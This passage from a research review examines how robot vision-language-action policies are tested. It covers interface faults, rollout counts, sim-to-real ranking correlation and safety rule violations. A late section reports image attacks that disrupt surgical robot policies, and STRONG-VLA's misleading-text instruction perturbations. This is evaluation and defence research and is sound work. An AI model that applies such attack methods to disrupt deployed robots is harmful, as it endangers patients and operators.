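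A second stage puts more rollouts near the boundary between success and failure. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, found the bins with a success rate of 30% to 70%, and drew 10,000 more Franka scenes from the ranges those bins span. In 30% of these scenes, friction was below 0.3 and mass was at least 0.5 kg.

Sampling near the boundary is a good idea, but choosing each parameter's range separately is a crude way to do it. A friction value with 50% success on average may be easy for a light object and hopeless for a heavy one. Kim reports that the second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from uniform sampling within the same ranges.

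The main evidence for the method is a model that predicts which scenes will fail. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780 with the second stage. The two figures come from different sets of scenes, one twice as large as the other, so the gain may not come from where the new scenes lie.

### Checking the friction formula

Kim also fitted a simpler model with only friction μ and mass *m* in kilograms:

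$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = -1.469 + 3.691\,\mu - 0.419\,m - 1.400\,\mu m$$

The logit is zero when the success probability is 50%, so the friction needed for 50% success is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

| Mass | Friction needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 |
| 1.4 kg | 1.19 |

The paper's text correctly gives 0.43 as the friction coefficient for 50% success with a 0.1 kg object, but its figure of 0.62 for a 1 kg object is too low. The formula reaches 0.62 at about 0.64 kg. For a 1 kg object with that friction coefficient, the fitted model predicts 39% success.

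The error matters because Kim suggests turning such thresholds into operating rules. One proposed rule is to handle only objects with friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. Close to both limits, the same model predicts a success rate of about one third, averaged over the other parameters, but ROBOGATE requires 92% before a policy may be deployed.

The boundary also describes only this script and gripper. It averages over balls and boxes too wide for the gripper to close on, so part of the apparent effect of friction and mass may come from objects the arm could never have picked up.

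### Seven VLAs without a single success

In the second experiment, Kim ran seven VLA checkpoints on 68 pick-and-place scenes: 20 nominal, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial and 23 with random variation. The models were π0, OpenVLA, SmolVLA, two sizes of the older open model Octo, and GR00T N1.6 with and without fine-tuning. All seven failed every scene, while the scripted controller solved all 68.

Kim fine-tuned GR00T on LIBERO-Spatial for 20,000 steps, and the resulting checkpoint succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes in MuJoCo. Kim concludes that the policy doesn't transfer between simulators and that academic benchmarks don't predict whether a robot is ready for industrial use.

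The conclusion may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. All seven models failed even the nominal scenes, with standard lighting and centred objects. A perturbation can't lower a success rate of zero, so the 48 harder scenes add no information about robustness. Either a very large difference between simulators or a mistake in the connection could explain the zeros.

**Actions.** ROBOGATE multiplies every model's position output by 2 cm and its rotation output by 0.05 radians. LIBERO's controller uses 5 cm and 0.5 radians. If GR00T's outputs are in LIBERO's units, the arm makes only 40% of each intended shift and 10% of each rotation. All 68 of GR00T's failures were grasps that missed the object, after an average of 2.2 s. An arm that moves too little and then closes its gripper at the planned time would fail this way, but so would one whose policy locates the object incorrectly.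 SmolVLA collided with something in 66 of 68 scenes, and Kim names wrong action scaling as the likely cause, but rules out an interface fault for the other models.

**Images.** The GR00T checkpoint takes a front and a wrist image, but ROBOGATE's server is described as providing a single screen-capture camera. Losing the wrist view can hurt performance, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Plus.

Kim calls the conditions in the two simulators "otherwise-identical", but later lists differences in object meshes, tables, cameras, lighting and rendering as reasons for the gap. Any of these scene differences could make the policy fail. Camera shifts in LIBERO-Plus often did, even though the simulator stayed the same.

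Kim describes fine-tuning for only one of the seven checkpoints. If the other six ran with base weights, a tester should expect them to score near zero.

Kim rejects a pipeline fault as the explanation because the scripted controller succeeds in the same scenes. The script's success shows that the arm can reach the objects and the success check works. But the script doesn't depend on the parts in doubt, which are the camera images, the model's robot-state input and the scaling of the model's output.

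A better control would replay recorded LIBERO actions through the same conversion code in a copy of the LIBERO scene. If the arm didn't retrace the demonstration, the conversion would be wrong. A tester could then run GR00T in that copy and replace the renderer, the meshes and the camera positions one at a time.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The episode limit is 15 s, yet the average episode of the GR00T base model lasts 64.3 s. Octo-Small has 8 collisions in one table and 14 in an appendix. The fine-tuned GR00T receives a "Confidence Score" of 49 out of 100, but under the published weights a policy that never succeeds can score at most 45. Even a correct score would be hard to interpret, since a policy earns points for missing the object quickly.

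### How much one wrong setting can cost

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that interface faults produce zeros like these. In *vla-eval*, they connected six published VLA codebases to three benchmarks and tried to reproduce the reported scores. Several attempts failed at first because of a single setting that the original papers didn't document.

| Model and test | What was wrong | Success with the fault | Success without it |
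|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO | robot state read from the wrong source | 42% | 97.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | rotation angles in another convention | 83% | 97% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Long | rotation angles in another convention | 56% | 95% |
| GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | no gripper pose in the robot state | 0% | 59.7% |

The GR00T case is the closest to ROBOGATE's. The model takes the gripper's pose as an input, but only an internal version of SimplerEnv supplied it, not the official one. Choi and colleagues added the missing parts, and the score rose from zero to within eight points of the published one. A tester who had stopped at zero could have reported that the model failed completely to transfer to SimplerEnv.

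None of these faults causes an error message. A rotation of 190° one way gives the same orientation as a rotation of 170° the other way, but a policy trained on one form may fail when given the other. Confusing absolute positions with relative movements also leads to a 0% success rate, and it causes no error because both consist of seven numbers.

Smaller faults are more dangerous for a robustness study because the resulting scores look plausible. OpenVLA's score fell by about three points when the harness didn't crop the image as in training. Wrong rotation angles lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Goal by 14 points, about as much as many perturbations do.

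With the settings corrected, five of the six codebases scored within one point of their published LIBERO results. The sixth, GR00T N1.6, used a third-party checkpoint and scored 2.1 points lower than published. Choi and colleagues found the faults by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code, which is slow but needs few rollouts.

### How many rollouts are enough?

A correct test can still mislead if it is too small. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 rollouts in the original scene and 40 of 50 after the tester moves the lamp. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, calculate the uncertainty of such rates with the Wilson interval:

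$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of rollouts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 successes in 50 rollouts, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, and for 40 successes in 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

The two intervals overlap, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so it is better to calculate an interval for the drop itself. The method Jiang and colleagues use gives an interval of −4 to +24 points, so the lamp may have had no effect, or it may have reduced the policy's successes by a quarter. A tester needs about 200 independent rollouts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 80%.

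Running the same start states in both conditions can reduce this number. The tester then looks only at the states where the outcome changed. If five successes became failures and no failures became successes, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. If ten successes became failures and five failures became successes, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a result at least this one-sided about 15% of the time.

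Most papers publish only the totals, so readers can't make this comparison. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out which claims of a new best score would be significant for every possible set of individual outcomes. Only 19.8% of such claims on LIBERO passed, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin. Many of the other gains could be real, but the published totals aren't enough to prove it.

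Repeating one start state many times is also less informative than using many different ones. SimplerEnv's stacking task has only 24 official start states. Running each 12 times gives 288 rollouts, but a formula that treats those as 288 independent trials will understate the uncertainty about performance from new start states.

### Failures that a search finds by luck

A search has an additional problem because it picks out the worst results. Take the budget of Q-DEG, which was 3,200 rollouts, or 800 scenes with four rollouts each. Suppose that the policy has a true failure rate of 10% in every scene, so that no scene is harder than any other. The expected number of scenes with at least two failures is

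$$800 \times \left(1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3\right) \approx 42$$

In 42 scenes, the policy would seem to fail at least half the time purely by luck. About 275 scenes would have at least one failure and one success, which is all Q-DEG requires.

The remedy is to run the scenes again with new random seeds and report only the new results. With 20 rollouts per scene, the tester could keep those with at least six failures. The tester would keep a scene with a true failure rate of 10% about once in 90 tries, so probably none of the 42 would remain. A scene with a true failure rate of 50% would be kept 98% of the time. The check takes 840 rollouts, about a quarter of the original budget. If a policy is deterministic, the tester also has to move the objects by a few millimetres, or the rerun may repeat the first result.

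Luck doesn't explain most of Q-DEG's own findings, because π0.5 also failed in most of the new rollouts on the held-out scenes.

New rollouts have also become faster to run. Choi and colleagues cut the time for 2,000 LIBERO episodes from about 14 hours to 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the simulator in parallel and processing their images in batches. They used a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU.

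### Did the original score show the skill at all?

Jiang and colleagues question whether a policy's original score is evidence of an ability, so a drop under perturbation may not show that the policy has lost one. They trained a network of about 90 million parameters that can't process text and instead looks up each task by its number, much like *MINERVA*'s policies. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four LIBERO suites, within a point of the best published result on all but LIBERO-Long.

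These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test itself to pick the best of several checkpoints. The final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the best ones. But the method scored only about 60% on RoboTwin and 18.8% on RoboCasa, so those benchmarks are harder to solve without the skills they are supposed to measure.

Many perturbations also take the policy outside its training data. A failure there might show only that the policy can't generalize. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept their perturbations within the range of the training data.

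CALVIN's training scenes have blocks in many positions, but its standard test always puts them in the same places. When researchers drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, down from 4.17. Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks on average. These failures are harder to blame on an unfair test, since the policies had seen blocks in such positions during training.

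The next table shows success rates, in percent, when the researchers changed SimplerEnv's stacking task, in which the robot normally has to put a green block on a yellow one.

| Policy | Original | Colours reversed | Blocks start on other blocks | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7 | 53.1 | 31.3 | 55.6 |
| Dexbotic | 44.8 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
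| CogACT | 20.8 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 10.8 |

X-VLA and Dexbotic had the most trouble when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. The test may be partly at fault, because SimplerEnv's single fixed camera makes it hard to judge a block's height, and a policy may have to act as if the block is on the table. Testing with a second camera would show whether the policies fail because they can't handle raised blocks or because they can't detect that the blocks are raised.

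Policies do not appear to have adapted to LIBERO's stored start states, even though these have been public for years. When Jiang and colleagues generated new start states in the same way and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies, success rates changed by less than a percentage point. New start states of this kind are therefore a fair way to rerun a suspicious result.

### A protocol for a trustworthy audit

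The following steps catch most of the faults described above. They start with the ones that can make all later work useless.

1. **Reproduce the original score.** Run the checkpoint on the unchanged benchmark before changing anything. If the result is far from the published one, look for a wrong setting. If the policy scores near zero in nominal scenes, don't go on to harder ones.
2. **Check the interface.** Compare the images, robot state and actions from a few steps with those in the developers' own code. Then send a recorded demonstration through the same action conversion and check that the arm repeats it.
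3. **Check the scenes.** Show that another controller can do the changed task, and say what information it had that the policy lacks. Report how many scenes were discarded and why.
4. **Fix the number of rollouts in advance.** Use the same start states with and without the change. Plan for about 200 rollouts per condition to detect a ten-point drop, or more if many of them share a start state.
5. **Rerun every failure that a search finds.** Use new seeds, and report the failure rate from the rerun, not from the search.
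6. **Check the physics.** Record the seed and all motor commands, and replay the failures with a detector such as SimuGuard. Watch a sample of the flagged episodes, because most flags can be false, and a sample of the unflagged ones. Check successes as well as failures. If artifacts are common, repair the engine and run the policy again.
7. **Publish the result of each episode.** Include the versions of the checkpoint, simulator and physics engine. Another laboratory may not get the same outcome in every episode, since different graphics cards can change a policy's actions slightly, but its success rate should agree within the sampling error.

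## Do failures found in simulation predict failures on a real robot?

An audit that passes all these checks shows how a policy behaves in a simulator. Whether its results hold on a real robot depends on which conclusion the tester draws. The tester might conclude that policy A is better than policy B, that moving the camera lowers a policy's performance more than dimming the lamp does, or that a policy will drop the bowl in a particular scene.

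Different conclusions from simulation need different evidence to confirm them. Checking a ranking of policies requires running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot. Checking which factor does the most harm requires making the same changes in both places, and checking a particular scene requires rebuilding it on a real table. Many studies compare rankings, a few compare factors, and hardly any rebuild individual failing scenes.

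### Do the best policies in simulation also do best on a robot?

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SimplerEnv to test policies trained on real demonstrations (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated gripper followed the path of the real one. They then pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to photographs.

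Across six checkpoints tested on three groups of tasks with a Google robot, simulated and real success rates had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Developers often choose a checkpoint by its prediction error on held-out demonstrations, but that measure's correlation with real success rates was only 0.308.

A correlation can be high even if the simulator picks the wrong winner, so Li and colleagues also define the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

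$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot v_{ij}$$

Here *R_i* is the real success rate of policy *i*, *N* is the number of policies, and *v_ij* is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time on the robot. The MMRV is 0.03 if the simulator swaps the top two and 0.37 if it swaps the bottom two, which is a much worse mistake. SimplerEnv's average was 0.056.

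Part of this agreement was easy to achieve, because three of the six checkpoints are the same model, RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, after 15% of it, and at the end. Even a crude simulator could probably distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one.

Several newer studies take their real-robot results from RoboArena, a crowdsourced platform where people compare two policies without knowing which is which. The platform turns these judgements into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. *RoboLab* (2026) and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compare RoboArena's results with those of physics simulators, while *WorldComposer* (2026) compares simulated and real success on three tasks.

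*RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replace the physics engine with a learned *world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. GPT-4o or GPT-5 then judges the predicted video.

| Study | Tested in | Policies | Pearson correlation | Agreement of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | physics simulator | 6 | 0.92 | MMRV 0.056 |
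| *WorldComposer* | physics simulator | 4 | 0.91 | – |
| *MolmoSpaces*, picking only | physics simulator | several | 0.96 | Spearman 0.98 |
| *RoboLab* | physics simulator | 4 | 0.68 | Spearman 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | world model | 8 | 0.99 | Spearman 0.97 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | world model | 6 | 0.98 | MMRV 0.002 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies, and a value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. With four policies, as in *RoboLab*, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also had an easier task than a simulator. It received the policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome, so the policy never had to react to simulated images.

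A high correlation can also be mostly due to one policy that performs very differently from the rest. *AnyRank* (2026) compares the real-robot results of seven RoboArena policies with their results in a world model on 40 scenes. The overall correlation was high, but the world model predicted the order of the other six policies poorly when PG-Bin was excluded. A small real-robot test with 20 evaluations per policy also ranked those six poorly, so they may have been too close to rank with so little data. Faulty physics can also change the order of closely matched policies. For example, LingBot-VA overtook HyVLA once researchers excluded the episodes with contact artifacts.

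### One set of policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7 on up to nine matched tasks in three simulated benchmarks and on a real Franka arm, varying the look of the scene, the layout, the instruction, and the object to be handled.

The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real policy rankings was 0.70 for REALM, which runs on Isaac Sim, 0.58 for VLA-Arena, which runs on MuJoCo, and 0.40 for SimplerEnv. The correlations behind these averages varied widely. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking exactly when the instruction changed, but its correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed. Under those appearance changes, GR00T N1.7 ranked first on the robot but fourth in VLA-Arena, and π0-FAST ranked last on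 the robot but second in VLA-Arena.

The real ranking is uncertain too. The researchers ran 1,115 real rollouts, but only five for each combination of policy, task and kind of change. Each policy therefore had about 45 rollouts per kind of change across all tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Policies that differ by less than that could easily swap places if someone repeated the test.

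Policies trained on real images may also do badly in simulation because the images look unfamiliar. *MESA* (2026) ran checkpoints trained on real DROID data in its simulator, and they succeeded too rarely to rank. After fine-tuning on simulated data, the same kinds of models ranked in the same order as on real robots in RoboArena, except for one swapped pair. This comparison is evidence about the models' designs, but the checkpoints tested in simulation were not the ones that ran on the robots.

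A little fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations may be enough to bring simulated results closer to real ones. In the three-simulator study, ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With twenty, the policies' sensitivity to the different changes matched the real robot less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers needed the real results to see that ten was the best number, so a tester without a robot would have to guess how many demonstrations to use.

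Some researchers automate tests on real robots instead of relying on simulation. *AutoEval* (2025) finds that automated trials on a real WidowX arm agree better with trials run by people than scores from the SimplerEnv simulator do.

### Do the same changes cause the most harm?

Li and colleagues tested two versions of RT-1, one of them trained on artificially varied images. They changed the background, the lighting, the table's texture, the camera's position and the number of irrelevant objects, both in SimplerEnv and on the robot. In both, a new camera position or table texture lowered success much more than new lighting or extra objects did. Patterned tables lowered success by 25 points on the robot and 24 in simulation, while plain tables in new colours lowered it by 4 and 2 points respectively.

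The researchers also predicted from simulation, before they had real results, that the policy Octo-Base would be more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of corrected colours, while RT-1-X was less affected. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. This is stronger evidence than a correlation computed afterwards, though it covers only one factor and one task, picking up a can.

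The study of three simulators also compares factors. For each policy, it rescales the success rate $S_d$ under change *d* to a sensitivity:

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

$S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the changes, so the least harmful change gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The table shows averages over the five policies.

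| Where tested | Look of the scene | Instruction | Layout | New object to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | – |

The changes rank in the same order as on the real robot only in REALM. An average rank of 1.00 means that a change was the worst for all five policies. That change was a new object on the robot but the layout in VLA-Arena. A developer who used VLA-Arena to decide which training data to collect would have started with layouts, even though new objects were the bigger problem on the robot.

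The rescaling hides how large the effects are, because a policy that loses 5 points and one that loses 50 both get a sensitivity of 1 for their worst change. As on LIBERO, the ranking of the changes also depends on how strong the testers made each one.

### Safe successes and broken rules

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare safety as well as success. They fine-tuned π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6 on simulated tasks and ran them in matched scenes in Isaac Sim and on a real Franka arm. In the clutter task, the robot must retrieve an object from closely packed tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it must open a drawer while keeping the drawer's path clear.

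Each policy had 30 rollouts per task in the original scene and 30 in changed scenes, both in simulation and on the robot. In half of the changed scenes, the target looked different, and in the other half, the objects were in different positions. The table shows the clutter results out of 30 rollouts.

| Policy and scene | Safe successes, simulation | Safe successes, robot | Rule broken, simulation | Rule broken, robot |
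|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| π0, original | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6, original | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5, changed | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| π0, changed | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| GR00T N1.6, changed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The simulator ranks the three policies correctly by safe success, including in the cabinet task. Across all 12 combinations of policy, task and scene type, the correlation between simulation and robot results was 0.88 for safe success but only 0.09 for the share of rollouts that broke a rule.

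In the changed clutter scenes, the policies broke no rule in 90 simulated rollouts, but on the robot they broke a rule in 53 of 90. π0.5 completed the task more often on the robot, in 27 of 30 rollouts compared with 18 in simulation, but 14 of those 27 successes were unsafe. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected π0.5 to succeed less often than it did and never to break a rule.

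In the cabinet task, changing the scene reduced the number of rollouts that broke a rule from 27 to 19 out of 90 in simulation, but raised it from 29 to 37 on the real robot.

The simulator's physics may not be the only cause of the difference between simulated and real results. Peng and colleagues matched the scenes only approximately. A program checked the rules in simulation, while the operator judged the real runs and may have applied a different standard. The published totals also combine results for recoloured objects with results for moved objects, so they don't show which change made the robot unsafe.

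### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues avoid simulated physics altogether. Their method, RoboART, edits real camera images and estimates from them how often the policy will fail.

1. An image generator edits the first image of 100 episodes according to a written request, such as adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
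2. The policy processes the edited image. The method compares the policy's internal activations with those for ordinary training images and measures the distance to the nearest ones.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images roughly equals the policy's usual failure rate.

The predicted success rate under a change *f* is then

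$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

where α_f is the share of edited images that count as anomalies. If 90 of 100 images with a raised table are anomalies, the method predicts 10% success.

The researchers tested 12 changes on two diffusion policies for grasping, with at least 20 real trials per policy and change. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by 10 and 19 percentage points on average. Some of this error comes from the real trials, since 20 trials can't measure a success rate precisely.

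Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would matter more, which would have been hard to guess.

Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 real demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt that policy most: blue light, a blue table background and a different table height. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations made the policy two to seven times as successful under the three changes, and two to five times as successful with other light and background colours. The new data helped, but showing that the predictions were a good way to choose which data to collect would also require a comparison with a policy fine-tuned on equally many demonstrations from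 randomly chosen conditions.

The method can only find problems visible in the first image. Making an object heavier doesn't change how it looks, so the prediction wouldn't change. The image editor doesn't adjust shadows when it changes the lighting, and it may draw an added object differently in the overview and wrist images.

### Does a particular failing scene also fail on the table?

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* comes closest to directly testing whether simulated failures predict real ones. Its two printed plug shapes failed about as often on the real arm as in simulation. Q-DEG's real-robot trial compared retrained policies but did not recreate the failing scenes its search had found.

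A good test would also rebuild scenes in which the policy succeeded in simulation. Suppose the policy fails on the real robot in 40% of all scenes of a certain kind. If a tester rebuilds ten scenes in which it failed in simulation and the robot fails in four of them, the simulator has predicted real failures no better than picking scenes at random would, even though four failures look confirmed.

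Simulated and real results are likely to agree less on individual scenes than on averages, for two reasons. First, a person can place a bowl only to within several millimetres, so a failure that needs one exact position may not occur on the real robot. Testers can filter out such failures by moving the objects by that amount in simulation and keeping only the scenes that still fail. Second, a search for failures tends to select scenes where the simulator is wrong, so agreement measured on ordinary scenes may overstate agreement on the scenes it selects.

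### Image attacks on surgical robots

*Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, an anonymous manuscript under review, tests attacks directly on physical robots. The robots performed parts of two procedures, suturing and the removal of damaged tissue, on artificial models of the body. The attacker altered the endoscope's images before they reached the policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy or π0). In 560 physical experiments, the attacks reduced success by 61% on average.

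The researchers tested three attacks: a fixed pattern, a pattern optimized for each image, and a new method that imitates natural changes in brightness and contrast. The new method uses a network trained to produce the change in a single pass, which is fast enough to use while the robot moves. In one video, it made the robot drag a tissue fragment across the wound. The researchers label their video of the fixed pattern "ineffective" and their video of the image-by-image attack "slow and ineffective". Slow computation is a bigger problem for an attack on a real robot, which keeps moving while the attacker computes the next pattern, than in a simulator, which can wait.

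These trials show that altered images can disrupt policies on real robots. The researchers didn't first predict the outcomes in a simulator, so the trials don't show whether simulated attack results predict real ones. The attacker also needs access to the video feed, so the trials provide little evidence about printed patterns such as the adversarial tablecloth.

### Does training on simulated failures help a real robot?

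A simulated failure can be useful even if its exact rate is wrong, as long as training on it improves the policy on the real robot. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on increasingly severe changes, first to the instruction and then to the images, before fine-tuning it on unaltered data to restore its normal performance. The changes come from a fixed list rather than a search for failures.

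They applied this method to OpenVLA-OFT and tested it on a real AIRBOT Play arm. In task 1 the robot puts a cube on a plate, and in task 2 it puts a carrot in a bowl. Each real result in the table is the number of successes in ten trials, before and after robustness training. The LIBERO column gives success rates for the corresponding changes in simulation.

| Change to the input | LIBERO | Real task 1 | Real task 2 |
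|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% → 95.8% | 8 → 6 | 10 → 10 |
| Misleading text before the instruction | 1.5% → 86.3% | 1 → 2 | 0 → 10 |
| Gibberish after the instruction | 93.0% → 96.5% | 1 → 2 | 0 → 10 |
| Altered colours | 94.5% → 95.8% | 4 → 6 | 2 → 6 |
| Rotated image | 95.3% → 96.5% | 3 → 6 | 8 → 10 |
| Changing noise | 95.6% → 95.0% | 4 → 5 | 8 → 9 |

The results before training also test whether harmful factors carry over to the robot. Misleading text was disastrous both on LIBERO and on the robot. Gibberish and altered colours hardly affected the policy on LIBERO, but on the robot, gibberish lowered its successes over both tasks from 18 of 20 to 1, and altered colours lowered them to 6. The robot's policy learned different tasks, and the changes may have been stronger, so the simulator isn't necessarily the cause of the difference. Still, the LIBERO results alone would not have predicted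 these failures.

Across all the changed inputs, the training raised the number of successes on the real robot from 31 to 66 out of 100. Twenty of the 35 additional successes came from the two text changes in task 2, each of which went from 0 to 10 successes in 10 trials. That improvement is far too large to be chance, but in task 1 the policy still failed in 16 of 20 trials with the same two changes. Xie and colleagues didn't test a policy trained equally long on unaltered data on the robot, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

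The drop from 8 to 6 successes on the unaltered cube task could mean that the robustness training made the policy worse under normal conditions, but it could also easily be chance. Two policies that both succeed 70% of the time would differ by at least two successes in 46% of such comparisons. With the interval from the previous section, the true change could be anything from a loss of 52 percentage points to a gain of 19. The researchers would need about 80 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in success rate from 80% to 60%.
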